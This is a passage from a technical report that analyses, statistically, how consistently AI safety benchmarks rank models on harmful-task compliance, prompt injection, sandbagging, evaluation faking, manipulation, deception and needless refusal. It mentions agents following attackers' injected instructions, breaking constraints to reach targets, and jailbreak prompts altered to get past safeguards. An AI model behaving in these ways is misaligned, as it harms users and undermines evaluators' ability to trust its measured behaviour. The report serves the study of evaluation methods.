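AI agents carry out tasks with tools such as email and web browsers, so they can do harm that a chatbot can only describe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, May 2026) examines whether different safety tests rank the same agents in the same order, using 12 models and four benchmarks. AgentHarm measures how far an agent carries out harmful tasks for its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material an agent reads. ODCV-Bench measures how often an agent breaks ethical or legal constraints to reach a target.

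All four scores are rates of unsafe behaviour, so lower is safer here.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
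| Minimax M2.7 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | missing | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Nine of the 66 pairs are comparable, by this report's count. Llama 4 Maverick's missing AgentHarm score doesn't affect the count. Llama has the worst result on InjecAgent, so it can't dominate any other model, and every other model does worse than Llama on either AgentDojo or ODCV-Bench, so none can dominate it.

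Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most dominated model. GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.5 Plus, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B all dominate it. No model dominates Grok 4.20, because it has the best score on AgentDojo, even though it has the worst scores on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench by a wide margin.

It is partly a coincidence that the nine comparable pairs are so close to the 8.25 that four independent criteria would give. Ten of the 12 models score zero on InjecAgent, so that test hardly affects the count except by making Llama incomparable with every other model. If the other three tests were independent and produced ties as often as they do now, they would give about 17 comparable pairs among the 11 models with complete scores, but the actual number is nine.

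AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench account for most of the incomparable pairs. They rank 47 of the 66 pairs in opposite orders, so any suite containing both can order at most 19. Li and colleagues give a plausible reason for the AgentDojo side of this disagreement, which is that the models that fail every AgentDojo case are highly capable agents that follow all instructions, including the attacker's. They also caution that the negative correlation between the two tests isn't statistically significant after correcting for six such comparisons.

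Li and colleagues' main result uses Kendall's $W$, which measures how far several rankings agree. It equals 1 if the rankings are identical and averages one divided by the number of rankings if they are unrelated, which for four tests is 0.25. They found a $W$ of 0.10 with a p-value of 0.94, and concluded that the rankings agree no more than random ones would. The rounded scores above give 0.19 after the usual correction for ties. Both values are below 0.25, as they would be if the tests conflicted slightly, but 12 models are too few to rule out chance.

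### The suites side by side

The table below collects the counts. The last column gives the average Spearman correlation (the ordinary correlation applied to ranks) between criteria, computed for this report from the published scores. For the agent tests, it covers the 11 models with complete scores.

| Suite | Models | Criteria | Expected share if independent | Observed share | Effective number of criteria | Average rank correlation |
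|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 8 | 4 | 12.5% | 82% (23 of 28) | 1.3 | 0.93 |
| HELM Safety | 6 | 5 | 6.3% | 33% (5 of 15) | 2.6 | 0.28 |
| HELM Safety and AIR-Bench | 6 | 9 | 0.39% | 33% (5 of 15) | 2.6 | 0.57 |
| Agent tests (Li and colleagues) | 12 | 4 | 12.5% | 14% (9 of 66) | 3.9 | −0.02 |
| DeepSight | 14 | 9 | 0.39% | 2.2% (2 of 91) | 6.5 | 0.04 |

The number of criteria poorly predicts the observed share of comparable pairs. AIR-Bench and the agent tests both have four criteria, but one orders 82 percent of pairs and the other 14 percent. The shares for the two suites with nine criteria differ by a factor of 15. When the average correlation between criteria is close to zero, as the halving rule assumes, the observed share is close to the expected one or within the range of chance.

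These are small samples. With six models, one pair more or less changes the comparable share by almost seven percentage points. The pairs also aren't independent, because many of them share a model. GPT-5 is in three of the five comparable pairs on HELM Safety. If DeepSight had one comparable pair instead of two, its effective number of criteria would rise from 6.5 to 7.5, and with three it would fall to 5.9. The difference between DeepSight and the HELM suites is much larger than that, but the decimals are too uncertain to mean much.

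Some of the models belong to the same family. Zhang and colleagues tested two generations each of GPT and Qwen, and the agent study includes two sizes of GPT-OSS and two versions of Qwen 3.5. Shared training methods could make models in a family easier to order, because a larger one may be better at everything. Qwen 3.5 Plus does dominate the 35B version, partly because the two tie on ODCV-Bench. But the smaller GPT-OSS model is safer on two tests and the larger one is safer on AgentDojo, so neither dominates.

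The suites aren't a random sample either, because a count needs a score for every model on every criterion, and many evaluations publish only averages or charts. Nearly all of these models date from 2024 to early 2026, and developers have since released successors to most of them. A panel of current models could easily give different shares of comparable pairs on the same tests, especially where the tests are already saturated.

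### Why nine HELM scores order more pairs than nine DeepSight scores

The obvious explanation is that most of the HELM scores measure the same thing. HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the four areas of AIR-Bench all give a model harmful requests and score it higher for not helping, so a model's general tendency to refuse, discussed earlier, would raise all seven scores. DeepSight's tests cover behaviours with nothing as obvious in common.

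If this is right, adding another refusal test should remove few comparable pairs, and adding a different kind of test should remove more. We can check this with the six models that have all nine HELM scores.

| Criteria | Number | Comparable pairs out of 15 | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam | 3 | 11 | 3.75 |
| The same, plus the four AIR-Bench areas | 7 | 9 | 0.23 |
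| The same, plus BBQ and XSTest | 9 | 5 | 0.06 |

Adding four more refusal scores removes only two of the 11 comparable pairs. Adding just two more scores, BBQ and XSTest, then removes four of the remaining nine. BBQ rewards correct answers, and XSTest penalizes needless refusals as well as harmful help. Both also rank the models differently from the refusal scores. The seven refusal scores have an average rank correlation of 0.81 with one another, but BBQ's average correlation with them is 0.46 and XSTest's is only 0.11.

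Part of the agreement between rankings may come from similar test design, since the four AIR-Bench scores share a set of prompts, a judge and a scoring rule. But 11 of 15 pairs are still comparable across HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam, which have different makers.

Another check on older models comes from Kaiyom and colleagues, who scored nine models on HarmBench twice, once with ordinary prompts and once with prompts that an automated method had altered to get past the models' safeguards. Scores fell by 26 percent on average, with GPT-3.5 Turbo losing 56 percent and GPT-4o mini 10 percent. Most of the order still held, and 29 of the 36 pairs are comparable on the two versions, whereas 18 would be expected if the two sets of scores were independent.

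The same explanation predicts that DeepSight's tests will agree more where they measure similar things, and they do. On the three honesty tests, 38 of the 91 pairs are comparable, compared with 23 expected for independent criteria. Adding the other six tests leaves only two comparable pairs. The honesty tests still agree with each other far less than the three refusal tests, so a shared label like "honesty" explains only some of the difference.

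The gap between the suites could also come from differences in the models they test, so it helps to compare models that appear in both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beats R1 on all nine HELM scores. On DeepSight, Claude wins six tests, including MASK by 75 to 41 percent, but R1 wins sandbagging by 5.5 points, DeceptionBench by 18 and RUP by 19. On AIR-Bench, Claude dominates GLM-4.5-Air, which dominates R1, but on DeepSight none of the three models dominates another. These are only three pairs, and the two suites may have used slightly different versions of R1 and GLM-4.5-Air.

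The share of comparable pairs also depends on which models are tested. Four of the five comparable pairs on the nine HELM scores involve Grok-4 or R1, which did badly on nearly every refusal test. Among the other four models, only one of the six pairs is comparable. The DeepSight models' averages lie within 13 points of each other, and none of the models is poor at everything. If DeepSight had included one or two that were, more pairs would have been comparable. So the contrast between 33 and 2 percent probably overstates how different the two sets of tests are.

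*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training explains why models are so uniform on refusal and so varied on other criteria. It tested over twenty models in 20 areas and found that nearly all did well on basic content safety, such as hate speech and illegal activity, but that risks were much higher in areas like agents acting on their own and catastrophic harm. Developers have worked on content safety the longest, so their training data and filters cover its typical patterns thoroughly. Newer risks don't yet have settled definitions or standard training data. If each developer has dealt with a different selection of these risks, models will have different strengths, and comparable pairs will be rare.

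Shaik and colleagues, however, ran 26 small models, with up to 4 billion parameters, on five benchmarks and found that rankings varied substantially between AIR-Bench, HarmBench and SALAD-Bench, a third test of harmful requests. Small models often give confused or irrelevant replies, and the judge gives half marks to answers that neither refuse nor help. How often this happens depends on how complicated the prompts are, so the three tests partly measure whether a model can follow the question. The rankings also changed considerably depending on how the researchers counted the ambiguous answers. The high agreement between refusal tests in the HELM tables therefore seems to depend on the models being capable enough to refuse clearly.

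## What measurement error does to dominance

The counts so far use published scores without accounting for measurement error. Each score comes from a limited number of test items, and a different set of items would have given a slightly different score. Because the size of a lead doesn't affect dominance, an error of a fraction of a point can create or eliminate it.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model passes a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions, the standard error of its score, roughly the typical distance from the share it would pass in the whole pool, is

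$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model passes 90 of 100 questions, its score has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and halving that error takes a total of 400 questions. If two such models answer separate sets of 100 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 4.2 points.

### Dominance that noise hides

Suppose A is truly safer than B by an amount $d$ on every criterion, and each measured difference has standard error $s$. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. If the errors are normal, A comes out ahead on one criterion with probability $\Phi(d/s)$. If they are also independent, A comes out ahead on all $k$ with probability

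$$\Phi(d/s)^k$$

If a model truly leads on all nine criteria, the chance that it also measures ahead on all nine is 21 percent when each lead is one standard error and 81 percent when each is two. Researchers look for a lead of roughly two standard errors before they call a single result significant. Yet a model with that lead on all nine criteria would appear to lose at least one of them in nearly one case in five.

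### Dominance that noise creates

The opposite error occurs when one model appears to dominate another even though the two are equally safe on every criterion. By the halving rule, this happens with probability $2^{1-k}$ for $k$ criteria, which is 25 percent for three criteria but only 0.4 percent for nine.

Ties make this error more common. If two equally safe models tie on each test with probability 0.3, which is realistic for short tests near saturation, the earlier formula for ties gives a 4 percent chance that one appears to dominate the other on nine criteria. Errors shared across criteria raise the chance further. For example, an AI judge biased toward one model's writing style could favor that model on every test. If the errors had correlations of one half, one of two equally safe models would appear to dominate the other on nine criteria 20 percent of the time.

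A long list of criteria also does little to prevent a false finding of dominance when B is better on only one of them. If A is far ahead on eight criteria and truly behind by one standard error on the ninth, A appears to dominate B 16 percent of the time. Adding more criteria on which A is far ahead wouldn't change that.

A tester can measure spurious dominance by scoring the same model twice and treating the results as if they came from two models, since any difference must be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind.

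### Noise and the comparable share

Independent errors also weaken the measured correlation between criteria. If a fraction $r$ of the variance in each set of scores reflects real differences between models, the measured correlation is $r$ times the true one. If nine criteria all measure exactly the same thing, every pair of models is truly comparable. But if a fifth of the variance in each set of scores is noise, the measured correlations are 0.8, and by the earlier table only 48 percent of pairs look comparable. If half is noise, 20 percent do.

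Identical models would follow the halving rule exactly, since only noise would separate their scores. So a share of comparable pairs close to that rule could mean that the criteria are unrelated, or just that the tests are too short.

### DeepSight's near misses

DeepSight, where two of 91 pairs are comparable, is a good place to look for this problem. Zhang and colleagues' table of scores has no error bars, but the steps between scores suggest how many items each test has. Every score on RUP, the test of reasoning under pressure, is a multiple of about 3.1 points, or 1/32, which suggests 32 items. The same reasoning suggests 90 items for manipulation, 180 for DeceptionBench, 300 for AIRD, 313 for evaluation faking and 1,200 for sandbagging.

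GPT-4o matches or beats Mistral-Small on every test except sandbagging, where it loses by 79.58 to 79.67. It beats InternLM3-8B on every test except evaluation faking, where it loses by 96.17 to 96.49. If the inferred item counts are right, it lost each test by a single item (955 passes against 956, and 301 against 302). If GPT-4o had passed one more item on each test, both losses would have been ties and it would have dominated both models. DeepSight would then have four comparable pairs instead of two, and its effective number of criteria would fall from 6.5 to 5.5.

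One of the two comparable pairs is just as fragile. GPT-4o dominates Gemma-3-27B-IT only because they seem to tie on RUP, each passing 31 of the 32 items. If both models' true pass rate is 31 in 32, Gemma would score higher on a fresh set of 32 items about a third of the time.

Most of DeepSight's incomparable pairs are probably real, though. GPT-4o beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 on manipulation by 33 percent to 4, a gap of about five standard errors, while Claude leads on MASK by 75 to 43. By this report's estimate, sampling noise makes up about a fifth of the variance between models on RUP and less than a tenth on each of the other five tests with inferred item counts. That is far too little noise to make strongly correlated criteria look unrelated. The estimate leaves out other errors, such as mistakes by an AI judge.

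### Requiring a significant win on every criterion

A tester could require a statistically significant win on every criterion before claiming that A really dominates B. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, which *Familial inference* (2022) credits to Berger in 1982. The null hypothesis, that A fails to beat B on at least one criterion, is a union of possibilities, and the alternative, that A beats B on all of them, is an intersection.

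Testing whether model A dominates model B doesn't require the usual correction for multiple hypotheses. That correction is needed when each test adds another chance of a false positive, but here A must win every test. If A is really no better than B on honesty, it can pass only by winning the honesty test by luck. With a 5 percent error rate, that happens at most 5 percent of the time, however many other tests A wins.

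The weakness of the method is its power, meaning the chance that it detects dominance that is really there. In a one-sided 5 percent test, A has to be ahead by 1.645 standard errors, so its chance of passing all $k$ tests is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{s} - 1.645\right)^k$$

If A's true lead is two standard errors, it passes any one test 64 percent of the time but all nine only about 2 percent of the time. The last column below is for a weaker requirement, which is explained later.

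| True lead on each of nine criteria, in standard errors | Ahead on all nine | Significantly ahead on all nine | Shown not to be worse by more than 2 standard errors on any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | almost 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 21% | almost 0 | 44% |
| 2 | 81% | 2% | 92% |
| 3 | 99% | 44% | over 99% |
| 4 | over 99% | 92% | over 99% |

Drug trials face the same difficulty. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) describes treatments that must succeed on two outcomes, such as a migraine drug that has to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. If a trial has an 80 percent chance of success on each of two independent outcomes, it has a 64 percent chance of success on both. The FDA urges caution about requiring more than two, and it rejects loosening the significance level of each test to 6 or 7 percent to recover statistical power. With nine independent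 criteria at 80 percent each, the chance of meeting all nine would be 13 percent.

Adding enough questions would solve this. Miller calculates that, under assumptions he calls reasonable, a test needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Under the same assumptions, an 80 percent chance of detecting 3-point leads on all nine criteria requires about 1,900 questions per criterion, or about 17,000 in total.

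The test is also more cautious than its 5 percent error rate suggests, as *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) points out. If two models are equally safe on nine independent criteria, the chance that A scores significantly better on all nine is about two in a trillion. Liu and Berger (1993), in *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*, construct a less cautious test for normally distributed measurements with known error variances and correlations. It has the same maximum error rate as a standard test but is always more powerful.

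This test requires A to be safer than B on every criterion, even though dominance allows ties. If A is much safer on eight criteria and exactly as safe on the ninth, it dominates B but passes the test at most 5 percent of the time, no matter how many questions the tester asks. Saturated benchmarks make such ties fairly common.

### Allowing a margin

The weaker demand is that A isn't worse than B by more than some margin on any criterion, and is significantly better on at least one. If the margin is $m$, A passes the first part with probability

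$$\Phi\left(\frac{d+m}{s} - 1.645\right)^k$$

A margin of two standard errors raises the 2 percent in the table to 92 percent.

The first part is still an intersection-union test, so it needs no correction for the number of criteria. Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*, apply such tests to generic drugs to show that they are practically equivalent to the brand-name product. The second part does need a correction, because A could win on any of the criteria by luck. In the FDA's example, a drug with no effect is tested on ten independent outcomes. Each test has a 2.5 percent chance of a false success, so the chance of at least one false success is 22 percent.

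In an invented example of Miller's, a model called Galleon beats another, Dreadnought, by 2.5 points on a mathematics test but trails by 3.1 points on coding and 2.7 on multilingual arithmetic. At face value, neither model dominates. But only the mathematics difference is statistically significant, so Galleon might really dominate. The 95 percent confidence interval for coding runs from 7.2 points behind to 1.0 ahead. A tester willing to accept a deficit of up to 3 points couldn't conclude that Galleon is good enough at coding, because the test has only 164 questions, too few to rule out a larger deficit.

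A margin puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model is better. Treating every statistically insignificant loss as a tie would be easier and would make Galleon dominant, but it would also reward bad testing, because no loss is significant on a short enough test.

The argument for margins is that a difference of 0.09 points on sandbagging should not matter, and that a relation one test item can overturn is a poor basis for a decision. But someone has to choose the margin, which requires the judgements about units that dominance avoids. One point means little if two models comply with 30 and 31 percent of harmful requests, but going from 0.1 to 1.1 percent is an elevenfold increase. Losses within the margin can also add up to one that exceeds it. If A trails B by 2 points on some criterion and B trails C by 2, each loss is within a 3-point margin, but A trails C by 4.

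A margin seems better for most comparisons, provided the tester sets it separately for each criterion before seeing the results. For rare and very serious failures, the right margin may be so small that it hardly differs from requiring A to be at least as safe.

### Getting more precision from the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing the two averages. Models tend to do badly on the same questions, so much of the noise cancels out. He also suggests asking each question several times. In an example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one cuts the smallest difference that can be reliably detected from 13.2 points to 7.5.

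*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that the error in a paired comparison depends on both models, so a leaderboard generally can't give each model a single error bar that works for every comparison. This is less of a problem for dominance than for ordinary rankings, because dominance already compares models in pairs.

Published error bars may also be too narrow. Test questions often come in related groups, such as several about one text, and these provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. On a reading test called DROP, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error. A jailbreak test that disguises each harmful request in twenty ways would have the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60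 percent too small. If the reported errors are half their true size, a lead that looks like two standard errors is only one, and the chance of coming out ahead on all nine criteria is 21 percent instead of 81.

Whether sampling error matters depends on what the tester wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, estimates accuracy on a benchmark separately from "generalized" accuracy, which extends beyond the benchmark's own questions. A tester interested only in DeepSight's 1,200 sandbagging items can say that Mistral-Small passed one more than GPT-4o. But people usually read safety scores as predictions about requests that aren't in the test.

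The choice of tests is a further source of uncertainty. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) note that one system can beat another on every quality measure on one data set but lose on some of those measures on another. They therefore treat the data sets as a sample and test a weaker kind of dominance that accounts for this.

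### Dividing a fixed number of items

Longer lists of criteria often mean shorter tests. If a tester has $N$ items and divides them equally among $m$ criteria, each criterion gets $N/m$. For a model with the same pass rate on every criterion, the standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N/m}} = \sqrt{m}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

So it is $\sqrt m$ times the standard error of a single score from all the items. Nine criteria triple it.

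Suppose model A's true lead over model B is three standard errors on a single test containing all the items, and A leads by the same number of points on every part of that test.

| Criteria sharing the items | True lead on each, in standard errors | A ahead on all | A significantly ahead on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 99.9% | 91% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 88% | 15% |
| 5 | 1.3 | 62% | 0.8% |
| 9 | 1.0 | 21% | almost 0 |

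The models and their answers are the same in every row, and A truly dominates B throughout. Some of the incomparability on long lists therefore comes from small samples. To keep each score as precise as before, the total number of items must grow in proportion to the number of criteria.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to measure the components of a skill separately. The guidance, which nine countries and the European Union produced mainly for capability tests, also notes that the number of items affects statistical power. With a fixed budget, measuring more components leaves fewer items for each, which reduces the power of each measurement.

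If a model responds safely 80 percent of the time, its overall score on AIR-Bench's 5,694 prompts has a standard error of about half a point. The benchmark divides those prompts among 314 risk categories, or about 18 per category, so the standard error in a single category is about 9 points. Even if one model were truly 10 points safer than another in every category, it would almost certainly score lower than the other in at least one.

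## How splitting or merging criteria changes which models are comparable

A tester can report the same model answers on AIR-Bench as 314 scores, as four, or as one, and this choice changes which models dominate which others. *Splitting* a criterion means replacing it with several narrower ones that make it up. *Merging* means replacing several criteria with one score that never falls when any of them rises. Testers can do either after seeing the results, so their choice of criteria can affect which models look better.

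### Merging preserves dominance

Suppose a tester merges some criteria using a rule, such as an average, that rises whenever any one of its parts rises. If model A dominates model B on the original criteria, it still does after the merge. We can see this by changing B's original scores into A's one at a time. No change lowers any of B's scores on the new criteria, because A is at least as good on every original one. Each change where A is strictly better raises one of them.

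Every pair of models that is comparable on the longer list therefore stays comparable, in the same direction, on the merged list. It follows that two models that are incomparable on the merged list are also incomparable on the longer one, so splitting criteria can remove comparable pairs but cannot add any.

Some merges meet only the weaker condition that the merged score never falls when a part improves. Taking the minimum is an example, because the minimum stays the same when any score other than the lowest improves. If A scores 90 and 60 on two tests and B scores 80 and 60, A dominates B, but both have a minimum of 60. Such a merge can therefore turn dominance into a tie, but it can't reverse the order of the two models.

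### Copies change averages but not dominance

Adding an exact copy of a criterion doesn't affect dominance, because the copy only repeats a condition that a model already had to meet, but it can change the models' averages. In the invented table, A averages 88.7 and C averages 88.0. If the tester counts the score for answering harmless requests twice, A averages 89.0 and C averages 90.5, so C now has the higher average, but the two models are still incomparable.

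Adding a merged score alongside its parts doesn't change which models are comparable either. If AIR-Bench's broader scores are averages of its 314 narrow ones, using both sets orders the same pairs of models as using the 314 alone. Adding a near copy of a criterion can make some pairs incomparable, because two tests of the same behaviour with different prompts can disagree about closely matched models, if only through sampling error.

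### Changes that only look like splitting or merging

The rule applies only if each merged score is calculated from its component scores alone, using the same function for every model. Testers can break either condition without noticing.

Adding a second way of scoring the same answers can end one model's dominance over another. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) mainly reports the refusal rate, the share of answers that get full marks. Others report the mean score, which also counts the half marks for ambiguous answers. Suppose one model refuses 60 percent of requests and fully complies with the rest, while another refuses 50 percent, is ambiguous on 40 percent and complies with 10 percent. The first has the higher refusal rate, but the second has the higher mean score, 0.70 to 0.60.

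New prompts have the same effect. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026), a successor to AIR-Bench, adds 21 risk categories from recent regulations and policy documents, for a total of 335, and rewrites all the old prompts. On the 2024 prompts, Kimi K2 beats Grok 4.3 by 0.81 to 0.74. On the new English prompts, with the same judge, Grok wins by 0.72 to 0.62. A model that dominated another on the old list could therefore be dominated by it on the new one, even though the new list looks like an extension of the old.

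The second condition fails when models' averages cover different items. Suppose A resists 95 percent of easy attacks and 60 percent of hard ones, while B resists 90 percent and 50 percent. If A is tested on 20 easy attacks and 80 hard ones, and B on 80 easy and 20 hard, A averages 67 percent and B averages 82 percent. A is better on both criteria but worse on the merged score, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

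This can easily happen with AI agents, because some of their outputs are too garbled to score. When Wang and colleagues ran 300 items of the prompt-injection test InjecAgent, the number of valid outputs ranged from 116 to 300 depending on the model. Claude 3 Haiku resisted 76.9 percent of attacks across its 238 valid outputs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted 71.0 percent across its 297. If every invalid output counts as a successful attack, Claude's rate falls to 61.0 percent and Gemini's to 70.3 percent. Either convention may be reasonable, but only a score that covers the same items for every model is sure to satisfy the rule.

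### Two ways to group DeepSight's nine scores

DeepSight shows how much merging can matter. Only two of its 91 pairs of models are comparable on all nine tests. A tester who wanted a shorter list could reasonably merge the tests into three averages in either of these ways:

- The *honesty grouping* averages evaluation faking with sandbagging, then the three honesty tests (MASK, DeceptionBench and BeHonest), then the remaining four tests.
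- The *manipulation grouping* puts evaluation faking, sandbagging and the three honesty tests into one deception score, keeps manipulation separate, and averages the remaining three tests.

By this report's count, 33 pairs are comparable under the honesty grouping and 29 under the manipulation grouping. If the three criteria were independent, 23 would be comparable on average. Both groupings have three criteria and use all nine scores, but only 21 pairs are comparable under both. Another 12 are comparable only under the honesty grouping, and eight only under the manipulation grouping.

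Three models illustrate the difference.

| Merged score | Kimi-K2-Thinking | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Honesty grouping* | | | |
| Evaluation faking and sandbagging | 83.7 | 83.1 | 90.5 |
| Three honesty tests | 76.6 | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| Other four tests | 69.3 | 68.7 | 59.1 |
| *Manipulation grouping* | | | |
| Five deception tests | 79.4 | 76.7 | 75.9 |
| Manipulation | 1.1 | 23.3 | 2.2 |
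| Other three tests | 92.0 | 83.8 | 78.1 |

Kimi dominates GPT-5.2 only on the honesty grouping, and GPT-5.2 dominates R1 only on the manipulation grouping. R1's excellent sandbagging score prevents GPT-5.2 from dominating R1 when it counts for half of a merged score, but not when it counts for a fifth.

Kimi's win over GPT-5.2 depends on an average that hides a serious weakness. The honesty grouping combines Kimi's 22-point deficit on manipulation with a 19-point lead on hazardous knowledge, a 9-point lead on reasoning under pressure and a 4-point deficit on autonomous AI research, which average to a 0.6-point lead.

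### Plain averages can't reverse an order

No pair of models can be ordered one way by the honesty grouping and the other way by the manipulation grouping. Suppose A dominates B under one grouping. Then A's total is at least as high as B's in every group and higher in at least one, so A has the higher total over all nine tests. If B dominated A under the other grouping, B would have the higher total over the same nine tests, which is a contradiction. The result is the same with group averages instead of totals, because within each group both models' totals are divided by the same number.

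So if one model dominates another when each group is scored by a plain average, it must also have the higher overall average. Kimi has a higher overall average than GPT-4o, so no such grouping can make GPT-4o dominate Kimi. Merging all nine tests into a single score makes every pair of DeepSight models comparable. A tester who chooses the grouping can therefore decide whether a pair is ordered, but not which model ranks higher.

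This protection depends on giving each original score the same weight in both groupings. Suppose model A scores 90 and 70 on two cybersecurity tests and again on two privacy tests, while model B scores 70 and 85 on each pair. With equal weights, A averages 80 in both subjects and B averages 77.5, so A dominates. If the second test in each pair gets three times the weight of the first, A averages 75 in both subjects and B averages 81.25, so B dominates.

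Published averages have hidden weights of this kind. *AIR-BENCH Live* gives Gemini 2.5 Pro an overall score of 0.60 and Kimi K2 0.58. It tests each of its 335 narrow risks with the same number of prompts, so a subject with more risks counts more toward the overall score. If the 43 broader categories in its results table are weighted equally instead, Gemini scores 0.56 and Kimi 0.58.

Discrimination probably explains much of the reversal. It is one of 43 categories, but it accounted for 60 of the original 314 risks because the taxonomy combines three kinds of discriminatory activity with 20 personal characteristics, such as age and religion. Gemini beats Kimi in this category by 0.63 to 0.49.

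### Choosing how to score one test

A tester also has to choose which score to take from each test, and the July 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues shows how much this choice matters. They asked whether a developer choosing a model could use one agent-safety benchmark in place of another. They ran four benchmarks, using each benchmark's official code, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Of these models, 18 have scores on all three of R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm.

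The three benchmarks rank the 18 models quite differently. Too few test items are unlikely to be the cause, because each benchmark's rankings hardly changed when Wang and colleagues resampled its items. The benchmarks measure different things: recognizing unsafe behaviour in records, resisting injected instructions, and not carrying out harmful tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore expect the benchmarks to disagree, and they say this doesn't invalidate any of them.

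R-Judge can be scored by specificity, the share of safe records that a model labels safe, or by balanced accuracy, the average of specificity and the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe. These are the counts for the 18 models, which form 153 pairs.

| How R-Judge is scored | Criteria in total | Comparable pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 3 | 46 |
| Balanced accuracy | 3 | 38 |
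| Both | 4 | 32 |

Three independent criteria would give 38 comparable pairs on average. Replacing specificity with balanced accuracy can both remove comparable pairs and add them, because it neither splits nor merges criteria. Fourteen pairs are comparable only with specificity and six only with balanced accuracy. For example, o3-mini dominates GPT-4.1-mini with specificity, but with balanced accuracy GPT-4.1-mini scores higher on R-Judge (0.78 to 0.76), so the two become incomparable. Mistral-Large dominates Mixtral-8x22B only with balanced accuracy.

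Balanced accuracy is the average of specificity and the share of unsafe records that a model caught, so we can recover that share by doubling balanced accuracy and subtracting specificity. If we count the two as separate criteria, only six to ten pairs of models remain comparable. We can't give an exact number because the scores are rounded. Many models do well on one criterion and poorly on the other. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, catches nearly every unsafe record, but only because it labels nearly everything unsafe, and its specificity is 0.04.

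R-Judge's official score, F1, can hide this failure. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of unsafe records that a model catches and the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. About 53 percent of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 1.0 on the first share, 0.527 on the second and 0.690 overall, which is higher than five of the 21 real models with valid results. F1 still satisfies the merging rule for any model that catches at least one unsafe record, because it rises when either half of balanced accuracy rises. A merged score can therefore preserve every dominance relation and still rank a program that gives every record the same answer above real models.

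### Why small panels are a poor guide to merging

A natural policy is to merge criteria that rank models alike and keep the others separate. This loses little information if the agreement is real, but the audit shows that results from a small panel can be badly misleading.

Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm was −0.64 across seven models but +0.02 across 18. The first figure made it look as if models that refuse harmful tasks also raise more false alarms. If scores are roughly normal, a correlation of −0.64 would leave a little over a quarter of model pairs comparable on the two criteria, and +0.02 would leave about half.

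Even with 18 models, the correlation remains uncertain. It ranges from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer is left out. The researchers also drew random groups of seven from the same 18 models, and a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Agreement between two tests is a stronger argument for merging them when there is also a reason to expect it. Across 19 models, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on a separate jailbreak test, after adjustment for general knowledge. Both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, so merging them would be easier to defend than merging either with R-Judge. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 0.17 to 0.97 when the researchers resampled whole developers.

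### One set of answers, several partial orders

AIR-Bench takes its 314 narrow risks from *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), which sorts the risks into 45 categories, the categories into 16 groups, and the groups into four broad areas. For example, insurance eligibility falls under automated decision-making, which is part of operational misuse, within the area of system and operational risks.

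The same answers therefore support at least four partial orders. At the broadest level, the older results discussed earlier left 23 of 28 model pairs comparable. *AIR-BENCH Live* publishes scores at a finer level for 14 models. Its table has 43 rows instead of 45 because it merges two discrimination categories into one and two privacy categories into one.

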